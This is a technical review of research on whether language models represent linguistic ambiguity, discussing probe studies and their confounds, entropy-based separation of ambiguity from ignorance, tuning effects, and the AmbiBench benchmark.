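Few probes have been trained to separate ambiguous from clear sentences in models without instruction tuning. *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) studies GPT-2 and two versions of BERT, an older model that predicts missing words using the text on both sides, but it reports ambiguity scores only for BERT.

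Bhattacharya and colleagues compared 461 image captions containing an ambiguous verb with 461 random captions from the same collection, which served as the clear sentences. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It scored above 50% at most layers, but a classifier using only weighted word counts also scored above 50%. In one comparison, that classifier reached 66% and the probe 58%. Words such as "man" and "woman" were among the strongest signs of a clear caption. Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded that the models do not encode ambiguity in an accessible way.

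This is weak evidence against an ambiguity signal. Random captions can be ambiguous too, and a caption with an ambiguous verb may be clear in context. Both kinds of mislabeling would lower the probe's score. BERT is also small and old, and it isn't a base model that predicts the next token. But the study shows why a probe needs a word-count baseline, which most later studies of ambiguity lack.

The same kind of experiment would be easy to run on newer base models. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes for grammaticality on base versions of OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. It left out tuned models because tuning changes next-token probabilities in ways that would confound the analysis. No one seems to have published a comparable probe for ambiguity in recent base models.

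### A few neurons for ambiguous questions

The best-known probe results come from tuned models. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) probed instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. They took their questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA, two datasets that pair unclear questions with clearer rewrites. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" omits the sport, and the rewrite specifies the NBA.

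The researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a question, trained a linear probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 of each. They then looked for the most important "neurons", meaning single coordinates of the hidden state. A probe trained on just one coordinate for Mistral and Gemma, or three for LLaMA, was nearly as accurate as the full probe. The same coordinates came up in both datasets.

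Zhang and colleagues also changed the neurons to see whether this altered the models' answers. They took ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly and measured how often it declined or asked for clarification after the change. The table lists results for AmbigQA first and SituatedQA second.

| Tuned model | Probe accuracy | Neurons | Declined after changing those neurons | Declined after changing all neurons |
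|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.3% / 94.1% | 1 | 18.0% / 23.8% | 68.8% / 73.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 90.7% / 95.4% | 3 | 52.0% / 50.4% | 62.8% / 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.3% / 97.1% | 1 | 13.2% / 11.6% | 53.6% / 56.8% |

The opposite change made the models answer between 16.6% and 56.2% of the questions that they had originally declined.

These are strong results on their face, but question length could explain a lot of the probe accuracy. The clear questions are rewrites with details added, so they tend to be longer. Averaging over tokens also makes length easy to detect. Many language models have a few coordinates that take a huge, nearly constant value c at the first token and stay comparatively small afterwards. For a question with T tokens, the average of such a coordinate is approximately

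c / T

With c = 300, a 10-token question has an average of 30 and a 15-token question has an average of 20. A probe could use this average alone to separate short questions from long ones.

If the neurons are coordinates of this kind, that would explain why one neuron is sometimes enough, why the same ones work for both datasets, and why the signal appears within the first few layers. Length may not be the whole explanation, but Zhang and colleagues compared their probe only with prompting and other model-based methods, not with length or word counts. They did find that probes trained on these neurons rarely classified questions from TriviaQA, a set of mostly clear trivia questions, as ambiguous. But trivia questions are often long, so a length detector could produce the same result.

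The method for finding the neurons has a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the coordinates with the largest probe weights and measured how far accuracy fell. Noise ε in coordinate i changes the probe's total by w_i × ε, so noise of a given size necessarily causes the most disruption in the coordinates with the largest weights. The same information could still be available elsewhere in the hidden state. Testing this would require removing the coordinate and training a new probe, as the title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends. The near-full accuracy of the small probes shows that a few neurons are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

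The steering results are also hard to interpret as evidence about ambiguity. The steering direction came from comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined with clear questions, so it mixes ambiguity with the tendency to decline. Hanna and Mueller changed an equal number of random features as a control, but the comparisons here were with larger sets of highly weighted neurons and with the whole hidden state. The finding that the neurons influence whether a tuned assistant answers is useful for developers, but it doesn't establish what the neurons detect.

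### Sentences about a telescope

*Trick or Neat* also reports high probe accuracy, this time for structural ambiguity. The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on variants of sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope". When they asked the models whether the structurally ambiguous sentences and their variants were ambiguous, average accuracy was 0.36 for Mistral, 0.44 for Qwen2.5, 0.46 for Llama 3 and 0.53 for Gemma, which answered "yes" almost every time. A linear probe on the hidden state of the last noun or the final punctuation mark reached 0.9 or higher from layer 5 onwards.

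The probe used only 142 sentences, all variants of the telescope sentence. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the sentence ambiguous, while replacing it with "dress", "book" or "gyroscope" removes the ambiguity because people don't use these things to see. The label therefore depends largely on whether the last noun is an optical instrument. Any reasonable language model represents that difference in the noun's hidden state, so a probe could reach 0.9 without detecting that the sentence has two readings.

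The results for earlier words suggest that 0.5 is also the wrong baseline. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "man" or "saw" cannot depend on how the sentence ends. Yet probes on the first noun and verb scored 0.6 to 0.7. Those scores could come from an unequal number of ambiguous and clear sentences, or from changes to the earlier words that correlate with the label. Part of the score at the end of the sentence probably has the same source.

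A better test would give every verb and noun the same number of ambiguous and clear sentences:

| | "with the binoculars" | "with the hose" |
|---|---|---|
| "The man saw the woman..." | Ambiguous | Clear |
| "The man drenched the woman..." | Clear | Ambiguous |

Here the label depends on the combination of verb and noun. A classifier that adds up evidence from individual words cannot label all four correctly, and a probe for optical instruments would fail on the second row. If a probe trained on many such sets also worked on new verbs and nouns, that would be much better evidence that the hidden states reflect the available readings.

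Even a successful probe might detect only that the last noun is something one can use to perform the action. To show that the model has a general signal for ambiguity, the probe would also have to work on other kinds of ambiguity, such as "left the party" or scope ambiguities.

### Disagreement between people and unclear building instructions

Park and Kim (2025), in *Where do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?*, tested how well probes transfer between tasks. They used three models they describe as instruction-tuned: OPT-IML-1.3B and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2. They defined ambiguity as disagreement between people. In two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An example counted as clear if all five annotators agreed, and as ambiguous if at least two labels had two or more votes each. In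 a third dataset, GoEmotions, comments are labeled by sentiment, and those with more than one label counted as ambiguous.

This definition covers more than sentences with two readings. People can also disagree because a sentence is vague, because they know different things about the world, or because one of them made a mistake.

The probes, three-layer neural networks, reached 70% to 79% accuracy on SNLI and 83% to 89% on MNLI. They scored 50% to 58% on GoEmotions, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on middle layers were often more accurate than probes on the last layer, though the differences were small in the larger LLaMA model.

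With LLaMA 2 7B, a probe trained on SNLI and MNLI together was at chance on GoEmotions, as one might expect if disagreement has different causes in different tasks. More surprisingly, its accuracy on MNLI was only 56% to 58%, compared with 83% to 88% for probes trained on MNLI alone. A general ambiguity signal should not disappear when the training set includes more examples of the same task, so the probes trained only on MNLI probably relied on something particular to that dataset.

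The fall may also partly reflect poorly trained probes, so the failure to transfer is less conclusive than it looks. When Park and Kim trained on all three datasets, probes on the last two layers they tested scored exactly 50.00% on both SNLI and MNLI. A probe that always gives the same answer would get this score on a balanced test set.

Kaide and Inoue (2026), in *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析*, studied a task in which a person tells a model how to build with colored blocks on a grid. Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the current arrangement of blocks as well as the wording. "Put the green block on top" is clear if there is only one place it could go and ambiguous if there are several. *Instruction Ambiguity in LLM Agents* (Kaide, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, adds that the ambiguous class includes instructions that contradict the current arrangement, even though these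 may have only one reading, which cannot be carried out.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Only 9.4% of the 6,091 instructions were ambiguous, so a probe that always answered "clear" would be 90.6% accurate. Kaide and Inoue instead used macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight. They estimate that random guessing scores about 0.5, and always answering "clear" would score 0.47.

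When the prompt did not mention ambiguity, the models' own responses scored between 0.48 and 0.51, while the best probes for Qwen3-14B scored between 0.61 and 0.66. When the prompt included instructions to report ambiguity and examples of it, the probe's advantage mostly disappeared in the largest Qwen model, where the probe scored 0.625 and the responses scored 0.624. So some of the apparent gap between what the model represents and what it writes came from using prompts that did not mention ambiguity.

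The probe figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best from many combinations of layer and token, and the test set had only 72 ambiguous instructions. Even so, the figures are below the 0.732 that an earlier study obtained by training BERT directly on the task. Kaide and Inoue say they cannot rule out shortcuts.

Probe scores are above 0.9 when ambiguity depends on the wording, but about 0.6 on the block-building data, where it depends on the situation. The source of the ambiguity may explain the lower scores, but the block-building data also differ in balance, labeling and length, and the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

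### Control tasks and word counts

A control task tests whether a probe could have succeeded by memorizing its training data. In the method that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains an identical probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

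Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on the real labels. If each word always has the same random label in the control task, and the same words occur in training and testing, a probe that can memorize words may score 0.85 on the control. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is then only 0.05. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes this memorization as the main concern behind control tasks, because many words have the same label in most of their occurrences.

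A probe can also outperform random-label controls by using a shortcut. In *Refit the Probe*, probes for whether a sequence has an odd or even count reached at least 0.9997, while the control probes stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. This gap rules out memorization, but it would not rule out a shortcut correlated with the real labels, because shuffling the labels breaks that correlation too. In the telescope sentences, a probe that detected optical instruments would work on nouns absent from its training data, whereas random labels for new nouns would be impossible to predict. The probe would have high selectivity without detecting ambiguity.

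A more useful control leaves a probe only the suspected shortcut to learn from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe could learn how often states at each position succeed, but not which ones.

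They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B, and all 50 differences were positive. The same approach would work for Zhang and colleagues' questions, where shuffling the labels among questions of the same length would show how well a probe can do from length alone.

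Word-count baselines test whether vocabulary alone could explain a probe's accuracy. They use the same training and test sentences as the probe, but their input is how often each word occurs in a sentence, usually with less weight on words that are common across the dataset. If such a baseline performs as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything beyond vocabulary.

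In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four instruction-tuned models to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. But a classifier using only word counts reached 83.3%, and adding short sequences of characters raised this to 86.0%. Most of the probes' improvement over chance can therefore be matched without a language model.

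They then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking live stock levels, but the answer is in the request. Accuracy fell to 38.6% for word counts and to between 58.2% and 62.3% for the probes. The probes' lead over word counts roughly doubled, which is good evidence that the probes use more than vocabulary. But they also lost about a third of their accuracy, so their original scores had depended heavily on helpful wording.

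Probes for other properties give similar results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into levels of thinking, such as recalling and analyzing. Its probes reached 90% accuracy, compared with 73% from word counts and 16.7% by chance. An ambiguity probe with 90% accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison with word counts, especially when the clear sentences are rewrites of the ambiguous ones.

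### Comparing base and tuned models

Hanna and Mueller tested base models, so their results apply to base models without extrapolation from tuned ones. However, they tested only two kinds of garden-path sentence in two fairly small models.

Probe results from tuned models are harder to apply to base models. If a probe detects mentions of optical instruments or question length, it would probably work on a base model too, because predicting text involves word meanings and position. A high score on the base model would then be no more informative than the score on the tuned model. If the probe detects that a question needs clarification, the signal could have existed before tuning, or tuning could have created it by training the model on examples of when to ask. Results from a tuned model alone cannot show which happened.

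A matched comparison would give a base model and its tuned descendant the same text. Because the chat format can have its own effect, the experimenter should test both models with plain text first, then repeat the test with the chat format. The hidden states should come from the same tokens and layers.

The sentences would need labels that depend on combinations of words, as in the binoculars and hose examples, with ambiguous and clear sentences matched for length. The test set should contain new words and at least one new type of structure. Clear questions that the model cannot answer would help separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. Word counts and a control that preserves length would show how much of each score comes from shortcuts.

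The experimenter should train a separate probe for each model and also apply the base model's probe to the tuned model without retraining. If each probe scores 85% on its own model and the base probe still scores 83% on the tuned model, tuning has mostly preserved the direction that the base probe uses. If the base probe falls to 55% on the tuned model, the information about ambiguity may still be there in a different form. If the tuned model's own probe also does badly, tuning may have removed the information or made it harder for a linear probe to find. The experimenter could also run the same probes on Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints.

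It would be particularly useful to run this experiment on the Qwen models and Chinese sentences that Mo and colleagues used. Probes could show whether tuning shrinks the difference between ambiguous and clear sentences in the hidden states too, or mainly in the output. Changing the hidden states along the direction a probe finds, with random directions as a control, would then test whether the model uses that direction.

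The test set would also have to be larger than 142 sentences. If the two models' probes disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous 10% of the time, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.1/n) for n test sentences. With 142 sentences, only differences of more than about 5 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 450 sentences.

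## Telling ambiguity from ignorance in question answering

Suppose a base model answers "Who played Spider-Man?" 50 times and names Tobey Maguire 20 times, Andrew Garfield 15 times and Tom Holland 15 times. Each played the part in a different film series, so every answer is right under one reading of the question. Now suppose someone asks the model who played a minor part in an obscure film. It never learned the answer, and it divides its guesses 20, 15 and 15 among three actors. The semantic entropy is about 1.57 bits in both cases, even though the uncertainty is aleatoric in the first (several answers are valid) and epistemic in the second (the model lacks a fact).

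Translations and sentence completions have the same problem, because a model's outputs may vary more after ambiguous sentences just because those sentences are harder.

### Two parts of one loss

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the same identity that explains why training pushes a model towards the mixture of readings. Let p be the model's distribution over answers, grouped by meaning, and let p* be the true distribution. The cross-entropy, which is the model's average loss, is

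CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The entropy of the true answers is the aleatoric part, and the mismatch between the model and the truth is the epistemic part. With two possible answers, the values in bits are:

| Model's p | True p* | H(p*) | KL(p*‖p) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
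| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers makes a perfect prediction if the true distribution is also even, but a poor one if only one answer is right. Its average loss is 1 bit in both cases, so even the loss doesn't distinguish them here. A nearly certain model can also be either almost perfect or very far off.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any predicted distribution p over K answers, the mismatch is zero if the truth equals p. If the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, the mismatch is −log of that probability, which is at least log K because the smallest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K. Any score computed from p, including its entropy, has the same value in both cases, so it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

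Entropy is much more useful when only one answer can be right. H(p*) is then zero, so a model that splits evenly between two answers has a mismatch of exactly 1 bit. High entropy guarantees a large mismatch, and low entropy makes a small one likely as long as the model's average loss is low. Tomov and colleagues argue that entropy did so well in earlier research because that research mostly used questions with a single answer.

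The proof covers only the answers to one fixed question. It leaves open whether an experimenter could tell ambiguity from ignorance by changing the question, reading the model's hidden states or checking the answers against an outside source.

### Questions with several right answers

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets, AmbigQA* (2,553 questions) and MAQA* (468 questions). They deliberately study questions with several valid answers, not questions that a clarification would settle. Their version of the example above would be "Name one actor who has played Spider-Man", which is clear but has several right answers.

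They estimated p* by counting the passages in English Wikipedia that state each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. Still, how often Wikipedia mentions a fact may differ from how often people would give it as an answer.

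The researchers sampled 30 answers per question from three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and checked how well semantic entropy predicted the mismatch KL(p*‖p). The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger mismatch also has the higher entropy, so guessing would give 0.5. Each cell gives the base model's score first and the tuned model's second.

| Model | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
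|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.55 |

Entropy worked well on TriviaQA and hardly at all on MAQA*. AmbigQA* fell in between, largely because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, the relationship reversed and low entropy went with a large mismatch, as expected from the last row of the two-answer example.

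However, a large mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks knowledge. A model that answers Elsa every time is always correct and may have learned about Anna too. Its mismatch is still about 1.3 bits, because the researchers assign a probability of 0.01 to any answer missing from the sample. With 0.001, it would be 2.4 bits. "Epistemic uncertainty" here means distance from the frequencies in the text, which is broader than ignorance.

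The tuned models' entropy was zero for most questions, and their average mismatch was substantially higher than the base models'. If tuning had removed only wrong answers, the mismatch should have fallen, so tuning probably removed valid answers as well.

The size of the difference is less certain, because it depends partly on the 0.01. The models also ran at their default temperatures and cutoffs, which can differ between a base model and its tuned version. The base models' prompts included four example questions with answers, while the tuned models' prompts had only an instruction. The published formula also weights each sampled answer by its probability, although likely answers already appear more often in the sample. If the code does this too, a model that matched the Frozen counts exactly would appear to split its answers 0.80 to 0.20.

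Not all of a base model's spread across answers reflects valid alternatives, either. Larger Gemma 3 models had lower entropy and were closer to p*. Entropy predicted the mismatch with p* on MAQA* with a score of 0.69 in the 1-billion-parameter base model and 0.52 in the 27-billion one. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model often doesn't have the answer and produces arbitrary answers instead. Higher entropy alone is therefore a bad reason to think one model covers more readings than another.

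### When a model commits to one reading

Questions that do need clarification can have the opposite effect on entropy. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has more than one correct answer. The third lacks a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking what it refers to. All five models they tested were tuned, including GPT-4.1 and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

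When several answers were valid, measured uncertainty rose. If N answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N, and a method based on the probability of the chosen answer gives an uncertainty of log N even if the model has learned all of them. When the question lacked a detail, the models almost never generated a clarifying question. They answered under one interpretation with apparent confidence, so measured uncertainty was lower than for clear questions they got wrong.

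That comparison doesn't show that ambiguous questions have lower uncertainty than clear ones in general, because the clear questions that a model answers correctly may have lower uncertainty still. Mo and colleagues' tuned Qwen models did have slightly higher entropy on ambiguous Chinese sentences than on clear ones. None of Goloburda's models were base models, so the comparison also can't show whether a base model would commit to one interpretation as readily.

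*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compared ambiguous and clear questions directly, again with tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy barely separated the two kinds of AmbigQA question, with a 0.54 chance that an ambiguous question had higher entropy than a clear one. A classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.71 to 0.73. But on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are underspecified, hidden states did no better than entropy.

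The scores of 0.71 to 0.73 are also well below the accuracies of over 90% that Zhang, Duan and colleagues reported for their ambiguity neurons. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that the rewrites used as clear questions in that study differ systematically in surface form from the ambiguous ones. They add that the signal's strength in early layers suggests the probes picked up on this difference. The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, but the gap supports the suspicion that question length explains much of the higher accuracy.

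### Entropy over interpretations

Another approach is to measure the spread of possible meanings and ignore the answers. Earlier methods had a model write several clarifications of a question and answer each one. They then computed

H(answers) − average H(answers given a clarification)

If a model correctly names a different actor for each of three equally likely series of Spider-Man films, the entropy of its answers minus the entropy that remains once the series is specified is log₂ 3 − 0, or 1.58 bits. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Answers to Interpretations* that in such cases this difference equals the entropy of the interpretations, so the answers add no information.

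They also prove that a model's answers can make a question look less or more ambiguous than it is. A model that has learned only about Tom Holland might name him for every series, and the formula would then give zero even though the question has three interpretations. An ignorant model might also guess differently for two rewordings of one clear question, which would produce a positive value without any ambiguity.

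Nahum and colleagues therefore group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. Across three datasets, this method had an average 63.3% chance of ranking an ambiguous input above a clear one, compared with 60.9% for the best answer-based method. The new method needs much less computation, but neither is very accurate.

The method needs a model that can follow an instruction to list the possible meanings, so it suits tuned models. It is less useful for most experiments on base models, where the researchers already had the readings and wanted to find out how the model divides its probability among them. The answer-based formula suits that purpose better because it measures whether a clarification narrows the model's answers. If the spread in answers comes from ignorance, most of it should remain after the clarification.

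### Signs that base models separate the two

In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) tested OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. Their example of an ambiguous question is "What is a date?", to which a fruit, a day and a romantic meeting are all adequate answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a separate tuned model judge whether each was adequate under any plausible reading. For both ambiguous and clear questions, the share of adequate answers predicted whether the OPT model's main answer was correct better than semantic entropy did, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

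So the variation in the base models' answers was often justified. This doesn't conflict with the proof that p alone is not enough, because the judge adds outside information. It also doesn't show that the OPT models themselves contain anything that distinguishes a valid alternative from a guess.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for such information in hidden states. A model that hasn't learned Swedish geography might be equally unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". But only the first has essentially one right continuation. The researchers used a larger model of the same family to label such cases:

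1. Run a small model on text that neither model has seen in training, and keep the tokens at which its entropy is between 2 and 3 bits.
2. Run the large model on the same text. If its entropy is close to zero, label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it is also between 2 and 3 bits, label it aleatoric.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden state.

The main results come from LLaMA and Pythia, which are base models. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the large one, the probe ranked an epistemic case above an aleatoric one 94% of the time, while the best threshold on the small model's own entropy scored 54%. With Pythia 1.4B and 12B, the probe scored 87% and the entropy threshold 59%. Ahdritz and colleagues balanced the two classes so that the preceding token couldn't reveal the label. A LLaMA probe trained on Wikipedia also scored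 82% on computer code and 88% on a question-and-answer site.

This is good evidence that a base model's hidden states contain information about its uncertainty that its entropy lacks. However, the task was easier than a realistic one because it excluded cases where the large model was only somewhat uncertain. Including them lowered accuracy from 85% to about 75% in the comparison with LLaMA 65B. This scheme also counts the large model's own ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty. And a probe might succeed by detecting what kind of word comes next, since names, dates and technical terms are typical cases where a larger model is more certain.

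Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs neither a larger model nor a probe. They put a copy of the prompt with one candidate continuation in front of the original prompt, as if it came from another document, and measured whether the model repeated the candidate. They reasoned that a model would copy the candidate if it lacked a fact, but not if the choice was open. For LLaMA 7B, this test scored 68% to 71%, compared with 52% to 56% for entropy. But the score fell to 56% without a marker separating the two documents, and the test didn't work at all in Pythia.

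The probes of Tomov and colleagues did much worse. Linear probes on the base models scored 0.56 to 0.65 on the questions with several answers. They had to rank questions by the size of the mismatch between the whole of p and p*, which is harder than predicting whether a larger model would be nearly certain. The training sets were also small, with only 468 questions in MAQA*. The two sets of results are compatible because a base model's hidden states can indicate that a continuation is knowable without indicating how wrong the model's probabilities are.

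The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated on trivia questions with one right answer, so the spread of their answers to such questions is a reliable measure of their ignorance.

But a calibrated model can still fail to distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. For example, a model might split its probability evenly between two answers on each of 200 questions. The first 100 questions have one right answer each, and the model's leading answer is right half the time. The other 100 each have two equally common valid answers. The model is calibrated on both sets, although its mismatch is 1 bit for every question in the first and zero for every question in the second.

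Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether base models carry information about the spread of their answers before they start to answer. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these weights to reproduce the distribution of final answers that the model would otherwise have reached, directly from a school mathematics problem. Models that learned this easily were better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

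When the models reasoned step by step, the prediction was harder to learn and the base models were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. The answers were spread out because long outputs give a model more opportunities to go wrong. Neither ambiguity nor ignorance in the usual sense explains the spread, since the questions were clear and the models could solve them.

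### The curse of ambiguity

Spread-out distributions are also harder to learn. Zucchet and colleagues call this the curse of ambiguity, though by "ambiguity" they mean that many tokens could come next, whether or not the text has several readings. They analyze the last layer of a network, which turns a vector of h numbers into probabilities for a vocabulary of d tokens. Suppose that k tokens are equally likely to follow a context and the rest never do.

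The layer then has to associate the context with k tokens instead of one, so it can store fewer contexts, in proportion to hd/k. The vector also has to be larger. In the ideal case, 2k numbers are enough to represent every possible set of k tokens exactly, but realistic networks need more.

Learning is also slower. Each of the k valid tokens is the correct one only once in k times, so early in training the mismatch falls at a rate of 1/k. Finally, a model trains on one sampled token at a time, never on the full distribution, and the randomness of those samples leaves a permanent error proportional to (k − 1)/k. This error is zero when only one token can follow and already half its maximum when two can.

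To check this in a full model, the researchers trained a small transformer on artificial text in which each word depended only on the two before it. They copied the probabilities from a collection of children's stories, so they knew the true distributions. Among contexts that were equally common in training, the model's predictions were worse when more words could follow. The model consistently gave some probability to words that never followed, which made its entropy too high. Larger vectors and training on the full distribution instead of samples mainly helped in contexts that many words could follow.

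For natural text, Zucchet and colleagues compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 13B, both before instruction tuning, and used the larger model's predictions to approximate the true next-token distribution. The smaller model again differed more from the larger one when more tokens could come next. This evidence is weaker because the 13B model has the same difficulty with such distributions, and because regularities in real language can help a model with contexts it has rarely seen.

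The curse could explain entropy gaps between ambiguous and clear sentences even if the model ignores the second reading. Suppose that a base model gives 90% of its probability to one translation of an ambiguous sentence, none to the second reading, and spreads the other 10% evenly over ten mistranslations. For a clear sentence, the mistranslations get only 5%. The entropies are then 0.80 and 0.45 bits. The gap of 0.35 bits is not far below the largest gap in Mo and colleagues' CHA-Gen results (0.299 nats, or 0.43 bits).

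The curse's effect in practice depends on the number of possible next tokens, and a sentence's different readings account for only some of these. Hundreds of verbs could follow "He walked to the bank and", and most of them fit either kind of bank. The curse could therefore affect a clear sentence with many natural continuations more than an ambiguous one with few.

### Which entropy results hold up

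Mo and colleagues' averages support only the weakest claim, that base models' outputs vary more after ambiguous sentences. Even a modest difference in translation difficulty between the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences could produce the gap.

Their individual sentences are more convincing, though there are only a handful. A model that couldn't parse the cat sentence would be unlikely to split most of its translations almost evenly between the two valid readings, as the Qwen2.5-7B base model did. Ignorance also doesn't explain why changing "the old man" to "the weak" shifted the balance in the direction the noun suggests.

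The confound affects Aina and Linzen's GPT-2 results less, because random errors would not shift towards the correct structure when a comma or "that" is added. It hardly affects Kamath and colleagues' scope experiment, which doesn't use entropy.

Comparisons of base and tuned models need the most care, because tuning can remove mistakes as well as valid readings. Results on AmbigQA* and MAQA* suggest that tuning also removes valid answers, at least for short factual questions that have several.

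Researchers could test base models directly by adding a clarification to the question and measuring how much the answers narrow. If the original spread came from the different film series, "Who played Spider-Man in the 2002 film?" should leave mostly Tobey Maguire. A control question could add words that don't select a series, as in "Who played Spider-Man in the popular film?" If the answers narrow equally in both cases, the narrowing comes from the extra words rather than the choice of reading. Questions about obscure films, with and without similar additions, would show how much narrowing to expect when the model has never learned the answer.

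## Identifying the intended task in AmbiBench

Adding a clarification can also test whether a model resolves an ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with AmbiBench, a benchmark of ambiguous tasks. The model labels short sentences X or Y according to a rule it has to work out, and every sentence has two features that the rule could depend on.

AmbiBench has six rules, in three pairs. In the first pair, the label depends on whether the subject is a human or an animal, or on whether the location is indoors or outdoors. In the second, it depends on the pronoun ("he" or "she"), or on whether the sentence mentions a religious leader. The third pair is about proper nouns and negation. Experimenters generate the sentences from templates, so they can control how ambiguous a prompt is.

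### Two examples and an instruction

One type of prompt contains an instruction, two labeled sentences and a third sentence for the model to label. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" has the label X and "The director is in the museum" has the label Y. These labels fit two rules equally well, since X could mean either an outdoor location or an animal. The correct label for the third sentence, "The hiker is in the meadow", is X under the first rule and Y under the second.

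An informative instruction states the intended task, such as "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise." An uninformative instruction has the same wording but replaces the category with a note that it has been withheld. Each model received 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.

With uninformative instructions, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected when nothing indicates which rule is meant. Several base models did worse because they often produced something other than X or Y. The 50% scores could reflect random choice, as Tamkin and colleagues describe them, or a consistent preference, which would give the same average. For example, someone who always followed the animal rule would be right whenever it was the hidden rule and wrong whenever the location rule was. People apparently had such a preference for negation,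 since they scored 100% when it was the hidden rule.

With informative instructions, people made no mistakes on five of the six rules. Two OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, did nearly as well. The other models did relatively poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter base model davinci and the smaller models trained with human feedback.

The human scores are less precise than they look because only 33 people took the informative version and each answered one prompt, which left five or six answers per rule. If people were right 80% of the time, five answers to a rule would all be correct about one time in three.

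This test also depends heavily on following instructions. The informative instruction is enough to label the third sentence without examples, so davinci's poor score shows that it made little use of an explicit instruction. It could still use other kinds of evidence about the task.

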